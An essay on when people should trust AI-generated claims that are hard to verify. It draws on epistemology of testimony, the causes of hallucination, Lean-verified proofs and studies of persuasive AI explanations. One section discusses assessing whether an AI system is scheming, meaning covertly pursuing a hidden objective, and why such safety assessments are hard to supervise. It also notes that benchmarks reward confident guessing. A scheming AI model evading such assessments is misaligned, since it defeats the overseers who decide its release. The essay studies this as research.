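# Epistemic authority of AI-generated claims on questions that are hard to verify

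## How people decide which sources to believe

A source has epistemic authority for you when it is better placed than you to know about some subject, so that its word gives you a special reason to believe what it says. Doctors have this authority for most of their patients, and mechanics for most drivers. AI systems now answer many of the questions people used to bring to such sources, along with questions on which human experts disagree, such as how to interpret disputed evidence, what a new policy will do, and what is morally right. The person asking usually can't determine whether the answer is true, at least not quickly or easily enough to be useful. Philosophers studied this problem with human sources long before language models existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

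### Testimony and dependence

Philosophers use *testimony* to mean belief you gain from what someone tells you, without checking it yourself. Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, mention the patient who relies on a doctor's diagnosis and the minister who relies on political advisers.

People can easily underestimate how many of their beliefs rest on testimony. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed some of his own beliefs for which he had no evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He argued that if person A has evidence for a proposition p, person B can rationally believe p without that evidence, provided B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons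 to believe p. B's reasons are about A, namely that A has carried out the inquiry p requires, and they add nothing to the case for p itself. A chain of such appeals, in which B takes C's word that A is reliable, must therefore end with somebody who holds the evidence.

A layperson may be unable to carry out an expert's inquiry, judge the expert's evidence, or even understand it. Hardwig thought the layperson could still rationally believe the expert's claim, and concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Experts often depend on other experts in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the teams then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number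 in the paper.

Hardwig allowed laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert when they have grounds to think the expert is biased or dishonest. He gave less guidance for cases where experts disagree and nobody can rank them. He thought the layperson should then either suspend belief or accept that any choice between the experts has no rational basis.

### Experts and epistemic authorities

Treating "expert" and "epistemic authority" as synonyms causes a good deal of confusion about AI. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defined an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. An expert has to meet some absolute threshold, however vague, and not just know more than most people. If nearly everyone is full of false beliefs about a subject, someone who avoids a few of them is still not an expert. Grundmann, in a later chapter also titled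 *Experts*, illustrates this with two historical figures. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own time, although any high school student now knows that the earth goes round the sun. Franz Gall, who read personality from the shape of the skull, was never an expert, because nobody can competently assess personality that way.

Authority, by contrast, depends on who is listening. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, defines it with some care. A source A is a recognised epistemic authority for a person S, in a domain D, at a time t and relative to an epistemic good G (true belief, say, or understanding), if and only if:

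- S truly believes that A is able and prepared to help S achieve S's goals in D with respect to G, and
- A has this ability because A is in a substantially advanced epistemic position in D, compared with S.

"Truly believes" requires both that the source is superior and that the listener recognises this. "Substantially" excludes a source that is right 80% of the time when the listener is already right 78% of the time. "Able and prepared" excludes a specialist who cannot or will not explain things to outsiders.

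On these definitions, a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish, and an expert can fail to be an authority for anyone outside the field. People can also fail to recognize an authority, or credit a source that cannot help them. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, gives the example of Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, who was right even though she was not believed. Jäger calls a source like her a *de facto* authority. In *False Authorities*, Jäger (2024) calls a source that is wrongly credited a false authority. He distinguishes quacks, who wrongly believe they are competent, from charlatans, who know or believe they are not.

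The relational definition can apply to machines. Lange (2025) adopts it in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and argues that some AI systems may already meet it, though other philosophers object to calling a model an expert. Philosophers also disagree about preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them.

### The novice and the rival experts

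Goldman took up the case that Hardwig had left open, in which a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none worth relying on, and has no time to become an expert before deciding. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls settling the issue directly an extremely unpromising approach, because training gives experts a significant edge. The novice must therefore judge the people instead, as a juror judges eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asked whether a novice has comparable evidence about intellectual experts, and listed five kinds: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their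 track records.

How far each of these helps depends on whether the statements involved are *esoteric* or *exoteric*. An esoteric statement belongs to the field of expertise, and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one the novice can check. Technical vocabulary makes some statements esoteric, but Goldman notes that a novice may understand a statement and still have no means of assessing it. For example, a novice may understand a forecast of what a tax will do to employment, written in plain English, but be unable to check it.

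Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments, because they can't check most of the premises or how strongly those premises support the conclusion. Goldman thought that a novice could still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other raises, and the other never answers the rebuttals, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He put much less weight on speed and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Grundmann doubts that even the rebuttals are substantial evidence, because a quack may perform as well as a competent expert or better, and novices, almost by definition, can't tell good objections from skilful rhetoric.

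Agreement looks more promising, but counting heads can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, however reliable he may be. The reason shows up in the mathematics of updating on evidence. Let $H$ be the disputed claim and $X(H)$ the fact that expert X believes it. The force of X's opinion depends on how much likelier X is to believe $H$ when it is true than when it is false:

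$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}$$

If a second expert, Y, concurs, the novice should multiply this ratio by another:

$$\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ \neg H)}$$

If Y follows X blindly, the top and bottom of this fraction both equal 1, so Y's agreement doesn't change the novice's odds. The fraction is also 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. For example, suppose that each expert is four times as likely to believe $H$ if it is true as if it is false, and that the novice starts at even odds. One expert's word raises the probability to 80%. A second expert who reached the same view independently raises it to about 94%, while one who only repeats the first leaves it at 80%. Y's agreement can still count if Y has heard X's reasons, provided that Y tested them and would have objected to a mistake.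 Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth and holds that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts certify that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

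Outsiders can more easily find evidence about a source's interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder for a novice to detect, and it also undermines agreement among experts as evidence.

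Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Checking past answers seems to require knowledge that novices lack, but a statement that only experts can assess at one time can later become one that anyone can check. For example, ordinary people could not assess a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130 when Goldman was writing, but anyone in the city that day will be able to check it by looking up. Similarly, a car owner who has no idea what is wrong can still see that the car runs again after the mechanic's repair. Many such questions have countless possible answers, so a run of successes is unlikely to be luck. The novice can therefore infer that the expert has some special way of knowing without learning what it is.

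A good track record also supports the other kinds of evidence. Once novices have verified a few experts by their results, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train and the colleagues they vouch for. Without that starting point, relying on agreement and credentials risks being circular, because only agreement among experts counts and the novice does not yet know who the experts are. Grundmann thinks track records are too scarce to solve this problem, since they suit predictive fields such as astrophysics but not history, politics or philosophy, and even where they exist, often only specialists can understand the results. He relies instead on how science selects its members through training, open competition and criticism, and thinks laypeople should withdraw their trust when they learn that those standards have failed.

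### Coherence and verification

People give credit to answers on two different grounds, and this distinction cuts across Goldman's list. An answer has *credibility from coherence* when people credit it because it is fluent, internally consistent, or in agreement with other answers. It has *credibility from verification* when they credit it because someone checked the claim, or the source's past claims of the same kind, against something independent of the source.

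An everyday example from Goldman, who uses it for a different purpose, shows that coherence alone is not enough reason to believe a source. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You believe the descriptions because they are specific and consistent. Then you open your eyes and find that the speaker is blindfolded and not facing the road. The descriptions are as coherent as before, but you no longer have a reason to believe them. Suppose you then keep your eyes open, compare the next fifty descriptions with the cars, and find every one correct. You would have good reason to trust the fifty-first, even if the speaker was still blindfolded and you never worked out how they did it.

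A smooth argument is evidence of coherence rather than verification. The same is true of agreement among sources, unless there is reason to think they could have caught each other's mistakes. A track record is evidence of verification because it shows whether a source's earlier claims proved correct. Credentials are evidence of verification only to the extent that the people who award them have been verified themselves.

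### How a language model comes by its answers

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, they fit it to an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word), and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the words that actually came next receive higher probabilities. In *post-training*, developers train the model further to answer questions usefully. In one method, training from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers, and developers adjust the model to produce answers that the raters, or a second model trained to predict their ratings, score highly. Another method uses automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the known solution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly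 from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

Automatic checks reward correctness on the questions they cover, but nothing else in the process compares each statement with the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if the training text contained no errors. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no such patterns, so a model can learn to write a well-formed sentence about a person's birthday without having learned the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different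 dates, all in the requested format and all wrong.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the tests developers use to measure progress give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Human ratings can also discourage admissions of uncertainty, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. However, Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which feedback training reduced some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. These signals may not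 appear in the text, so a reader can see an equally well-formed answer whether the model has learned the fact or only how sentences about such facts are usually written.

Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts, and he gives the most weight to track record. That evidence may be unavailable when one of the experts is a language model and the novice cannot check its claim, because a track record requires statements that novices can eventually check for themselves. People alive in 2130 will be able to see whether a predicted eclipse happens, but a novice may never be able to check whether a tax was just.

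## What makes a claim hard to check

A claim is hard to verify when the people relying on it cannot find out whether it is true soon enough, and at a low enough cost, for the answer to help them. An eclipse forecast and a claim that a tax is just are hard to check for different reasons. Five obstacles can make a claim hard to verify, and extra money or time helps far more with some than with others.

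### Five obstacles

Some claims are hard to check because the answer comes only after the decision that depends on it. A minister setting policy this year can't know whether a forecast of unemployment in 2040 is right, and spending more money won't reveal the answer sooner. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, treats futurism as a standard example of a hard-to-check subject. Business strategies have a milder form of the problem, since their profits may take years to appear.

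Sometimes a good test exists but is too expensive or too dangerous to run. Economists often can't perform controlled experiments, so they fit their theories to existing data. More money would make some of the missing tests possible, but it wouldn't let a developer safely test whether a powerful AI system would do serious harm if it had the chance, because the direct test requires giving the system that chance.

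People then fall back on a proxy, something they can measure in place of what they care about. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a model is honest can count its false statements on a set of test questions, but that count covers only the situations in the test. The developer can pay for more and better measurements, but someone still has to judge how closely the proxy follows the real thing, and they can't learn that by measuring the proxy again.

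The reasoning may also be too hard for the reader to follow. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Experts have the same difficulty within their own fields. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs, even after hearing their authors lecture on them, and had to trust the authors and other readers. A reader can pay an expert to check a claim, but then relies on the expert's testimony. Over time, somebody may also find a simpler proof. Neither money nor time would help if an AI system produced a correct argument that no human could follow.

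Finally, competent people may disagree about what would count as a right answer. Two economists could agree on everything a tax will do and still disagree about whether it is just, because one gives priority to the poorest and the other to what people have earned. More data won't settle that, and time helps only if the debate makes progress. Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on which work is good, but much less on the big questions it addresses, so a competent reader can sometimes confirm that an argument is strong without being able to confirm its conclusion.

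### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a problem that combines three of these obstacles. Developers hope to give AI agents more and more of the work of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The paper examines which parts of this research people could check.

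Research tasks can be placed on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp* task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. A task is *hard to supervise* when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers tends to cancel out their unrelated mistakes, but not an error they all share. The difficulty also depends on the supervisor, since a domain expert may easily judge work that a non-expert can't.

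Bowkis and colleagues give the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light, as an example of a whole field misjudging a question. Physicists widely accepted the aether without supporting evidence, and abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because later work kept exposing earlier mistakes. Such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology.

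Their main example is an *overall safety assessment* of a new AI system. It estimates the probability that the system is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective:

$$P(\text{the new system is not scheming}\mid \text{evidence})$$

An estimate of how likely a system is to be safe should be calibrated, so that about 95% of the systems given a 95% chance of being safe are safe. A developer assessing one new system has no such set of outcomes to check the estimate against.

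Researchers assessing an AI system can't safely put it where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they collect indirect evidence. They test its honesty, study other models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probe its internal activity. They then judge how much each result reveals about the new system and combine the results into one number, allowing for the chance that several share the same mistake. These last two steps are imprecise, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people do both badly.

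Even the parts of an assessment that look clear-cut require judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did, and what to report. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove the need for judgement, because experts could still disagree about questions such as how relevant an experiment on a test model is to the new system being assessed.

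Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without much harm, but a developer with an overly optimistic safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Developers therefore can't rely on trial and error to correct such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues support this claim with argument and historical cases. They leave experiments that would measure how well agents do hard-to-supervise work to future research.

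### Experiments, proofs and conceptual research

Carlsmith had covered the same subject a year earlier, sorting fields by how people evaluate work in them. In some fields, they track a single number, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In what he calls *normal science*, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. He counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of checking are strong. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, neither experiments nor formal methods help much. He writes that "you think about it, you argue, you come to a view", and nobody finds out afterwards whether that view was right. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in these fields.

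The label "conceptual research" refers to how people check the work, not to the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Work can also change category, as some ideas about AI deception did when models became capable enough for researchers to test them. Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, even when all its evidence comes from experiments.

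One commenter on the essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. The commenter had tried to find out how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release as signals. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The commenter's explanation was that the 1-millisecond experiments had measured how long the chemical took to leave the gap between the cells, mostly by drifting away. Repeating the experiments would have reproduced both numbers, so finding this explanation required asking what the experiments were measuring.

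Carlsmith agreed that science takes plenty of conceptual thinking, but he asked whether people can test a claim once it is stated, and thought they plausibly could in this case. The commenter then pointed out that a reader can usually confirm that a consideration is missing when an AI system names it, but can't confirm the system's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that developers face a similar difficulty in getting good suggestions from AI in other fields, so it gives no special reason for pessimism about alignment research. That may be right, but it doesn't help someone reading a finished report. Experiments can test the report's claims but are much less useful for finding what its author never considered.

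### Answers that are easy to check once found

Computer scientists distinguish precisely between finding an answer and checking one. In a problem called 3-SAT, you are given a set of on/off switches and a list of conditions that each mention three of them, and you have to determine whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. There are $2^n$ possible settings of $n$ switches, but you can check any one of them by going through the list once. A setting that works is a *certificate*, a piece of information that makes a "yes" answer quick to check. Problems whose "yes" answers have such certificates form the class NP, and problems that a computer can solve quickly without one form the class P.

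Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applies this idea to the tasks people give language models. Let $X$ be what the model sees and $Y$ the correct output. $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the correct output is before anyone sees $X$, and $I(X;Y)$ measures how much of that uncertainty $X$ removes. No model, however large, can be more reliable on the task than

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

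The shortfall from perfect reliability has two parts:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The resolvable gap, $\delta_r$, comes from existing information that somebody could supply, such as a patient's test results. The subjective gap, $\delta_u$, comes from matters with no fixed answer, such as a reader's taste. Suppose the prompt settles 70% of the uncertainty, further documents would settle another 20%, and the last 10% depends on the reader. Adding the documents raises the ceiling from 0.7 to 0.9, which is the highest it can go.

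Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable when both gaps are zero, as in arithmetic or a formal proof, and compares it to P. A task is ideally verifiable when only the resolvable gap remains, as in medical diagnosis. He compares this kind of task to NP, with the missing information as the certificate. A task is unverifiable when there is a subjective gap, as in creative writing or open-ended advice. He proves that no fixed checker that sees only the question and the answer can always be right about such a task, because the acceptable answers change with the evaluator. Majumdar warns that these comparisons are structural resemblances, not formal equivalences. For example, a question may fully determine an answer that would take far too long to compute.

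A reliable checker can make an unreliable source useful. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, then 100 attempts will include at least one correct solution with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, the reader has no sure way to tell which of the 100 solutions, if any, are correct.

Majumdar's categories show which gaps more information could close in principle, but not what closing them would cost, how long it would take or whether it would be safe. They also don't establish which category moral questions belong in. A philosopher who believes in moral facts would say that the question of whether a tax is just has a fixed answer that people haven't agreed on yet. Whether or not that is right, a person who asks a model about the tax has no certificate with which to check the answer.

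### What a machine-checked proof settles

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns how long 3-SAT takes to solve. It held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation that their models had found. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for $n$ variables and $m$ conditions, as

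$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

As $n$ grows, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below $cn$ however small $c$ is.

Both refutations came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anyone can run the checker, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how confident they sounded or how often they had been wrong before. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* makes the same point about an earlier result on the equations of fluid flow, where a public Lean proof meant nobody had to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. The reader still depends on the checking program, but many people use and inspect it, and it applies the same rules to every theorem.

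Lean confirms that the steps prove the theorem as written in the file, but a person still has to judge whether that theorem is the one the author announced. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes how the Lean proofs differ from the papers in this case. OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper, with $(\log\log n)^2$ in place of $\log\log n$, which still refutes the hypothesis. Both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers used a model closer to an ordinary one. On November 6 Carlos Toledo, an independent replicator, reported machine checks that resolved the difference between the models. He also noted that whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

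In other cases, reading the formal proof has changed what people could conclude from it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and a company soon translated the argument into Lean. A mathematician's account, reposted as *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, reports that two experts read the Lean file and found that it assumed a deep theorem of number theory and proved that this theorem implies the counterexample.

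A starker example concerns whether P and NP are the same class. *p-neq-np-lean* offers a machine-verified proof that they differ, resting on two axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Arthanari's (2026) *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* offers a proof that they are the same. Both can't be right, so if Lean works properly, at least one of them assumes something false or proves a different statement from the one in its title. To find out which, a reader has to read the statements and axioms.

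Comparing a formal statement with its plain-language version is far less work than reading a whole proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which the reader has twelve such comparisons to make, instead of 249 pages of argument to read.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show why the theorem matters. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every setting only for problems with more than $10^{10000}$ variables, so nobody will use it to solve real ones. The refutation matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume it or something stronger. Specialists now have to judge which of those papers' conclusions to keep believing on other grounds.

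Understanding a proof is different from knowing that it is correct. As a student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a difficult manuscript, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and Cook (2026) reports another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These versions help people understand a result that Lean had already checked.

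### A policy report, statement by statement

Most AI-written reports contain both statements that anyone can check and statements that nobody can. In one invented example, a hospital board asks a language model whether to close Northside, the smaller of a city's two emergency departments, and receives a one-page report.

| Statement in the report | Main obstacle to checking it | What more money or time can do |
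|---|---|---|
| Northside treated 31,000 patients last year. | None | The hospital's records settle it in minutes |
| Closing it would add nine minutes to the typical ambulance journey. | A small cost | A few days of route data settle it |
| After adjusting for age and severity of illness, patients survive more often in larger departments. | The board can't follow the statistics | A statistician can check it, and the board then relies on the statistician |
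| Northside gives worse care than average. | The report measures waiting times and readmissions, which are proxies for care | Better measures narrow the gap, but somebody must still interpret them |
| The longer journeys would cost no lives. | The direct test is unsafe | Closures in other cities offer indirect evidence |
| The merger will save £40 million over fifteen years. | The answer comes too late | Waiting supplies part of the answer after the decision |
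| The savings justify longer journeys for the city's poorest district. | Competent people disagree about what would make this right | Very little |
| The board should close Northside. | All of the above | No more than for the weakest statement it depends on |

The recommendation is the hardest line to check because it depends on most of the others. If the five statements in the middle, from the survival comparison to the savings forecast and the judgement about the poorest district, each had a 90% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the chance that all five were right would be only about 59%. The recommendation also requires a value judgement, which can't be derived from the patient numbers and journey times. A board member who confirms those two figures learns little about the most important lines.

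Closing the department wouldn't settle the matter either. After fifteen years the accounts would show what the merged department had cost, but nobody would know what two departments would have cost or which patients would have lived if Northside had stayed open.

Some conclusions are easier to check than the reasoning behind them. Goldman's car owner only has to see that the car runs. Similarly, someone who can't follow the argument against the Exponential Time Hypothesis can still check it by running Lean. Policy recommendations seldom allow such a test, because they combine a prediction with a comparison to what would have happened otherwise and a view about whose interests count most.

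Even the lines in the report that are easy to check reflect choices about what to include. The nine-minute figure is for a typical journey, and the extra delay at rush hour may be much longer. The report also leaves out the option of closing Northside only at night, and the board could confirm every sentence without noticing the omission.

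## How fluent answers win belief

A hospital board member who can't check whether longer ambulance journeys would cause more deaths will still form an opinion of the report, based partly on how it reads. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information *processing fluency*, and they have long found that people more readily believe statements that are easy to process. Clear type and having seen the statement before can both produce this effect, although neither makes the statement truer.

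Treating fluency as a sign of knowledge is a reasonable rule of thumb, because people who can explain a technical subject clearly have usually had to understand it first. A language model weakens that link because it can write a well-formed sentence about someone's birthday without having learned the date. The experiments below mostly varied an answer's length, style or apparent source rather than how easy it was to read, so fluency is seldom the only possible explanation of their results.

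### Longer answers and confident readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each person saw 40 questions, either trivia or exam questions on subjects most participants knew little about. They read the model's explanation but did not see the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer.

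The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by how often people were more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models therefore carried a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

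In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The barest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The error-spotting score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the barest ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

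The phrase "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence considerably, whatever the answer's length. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' confidence followed the truth more closely. Developers could therefore fix part of the problem by making models' wording reflect their internal probabilities. This wouldn't give readers the knowledge they lack, though. Participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate in the matched cases. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model was right 39% of the time. The researchers also needed the correct answers to confirm that the internal probabilities were informative.

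Other experiments suggest that length and style don't always matter this much. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with various kinds of help. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale even when they were wrong, but those who read a model's explanation were less confident than those who read retrieved passages. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well confidence tracked accuracy, though the choice of dataset made more difference.

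### Doctors and false findings

The people in Steyvers's experiments mostly lacked expertise. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with experts. Twenty emergency and trauma physicians at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts that GPT-5 had generated. Half of the abstracts contained accurate claims, and the other half contained deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 true abstracts they read and on 23 of the 40 false ones.

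The ratio that measures the force of an expert's opinion also measures how much a doctor's willingness to act reveals about an abstract:

$$\frac{P(\text{would act}\mid \text{true})}{P(\text{would act}\mid \text{false})}=\frac{31/40}{23/40}\approx 1.35$$

Learning that one of these doctors would act on an abstract should raise a reader's estimate that it is true from 50% to about 57%. Even that increase is uncertain because there were so few doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.98 to 1.85, so the doctors' decisions may have carried no information.

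True and false abstracts received similar scores for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88) and almost identical scores for structure (3.23 and 3.20). Yesil attributes this to the polished prose, which may be right, but the trial didn't test it because GPT-5 wrote all the abstracts and the doctors saw no clumsily written version of the same false claims. The abstracts that doctors chose to act on did score higher for accuracy, precision and structure, but doctors who already believed an abstract may well have rated everything about it more generously. Their decisions were also hypothetical, and they might check further before treating a patient.

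Sometimes a reader could check a claim in minutes but has no reason to suspect that it needs checking. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study in neurocritical care, found that more than one in four of the references models supplied matched no real publication. Many of these had plausible authors, a recognisable journal, and a sensible volume and page number. A reader can expose such a reference at once by searching a database, but not by reading it more carefully.

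### Moral advice

Moral questions have no answer key, so experiments on them measure how good people think an answer is, or whether it changes their minds. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) analysed 286 US adults' responses to ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an action, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. An undergraduate had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The researchers didn't reveal this at first, and only seven participants guessed that any author wasn't human.

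Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair than the student passages, and agreed with them more. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4's lead was consistent but modest. Averaged over all the qualities, the typical participant preferred GPT-4's passage in only one or two more pairs than they preferred the student's. The same people said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice.

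The students were a weak comparison, even though the researchers had picked the best passages from a class of 68. GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer, despite a prompt asking for brevity. Once the researchers told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% identified it more than half the time, and they most often mentioned word choice and length as the differences. A peer-reviewed reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

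*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times's column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are. Raters probably can't reliably tell which answer to a hard dilemma is right, so their preference is good evidence of which advice people will find convincing but much weaker evidence of which advice is correct.

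In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT needs to give reasons to persuade people on a moral question. They asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing. Some saw ChatGPT's recommendation with its reasons, and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor".

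| Advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a very large difference, and neither the argument nor the adviser's name made a statistically detectable one. These participants followed the advice about as often when it contained no argument, although Goldman hoped that novices could learn something from experts' arguments.

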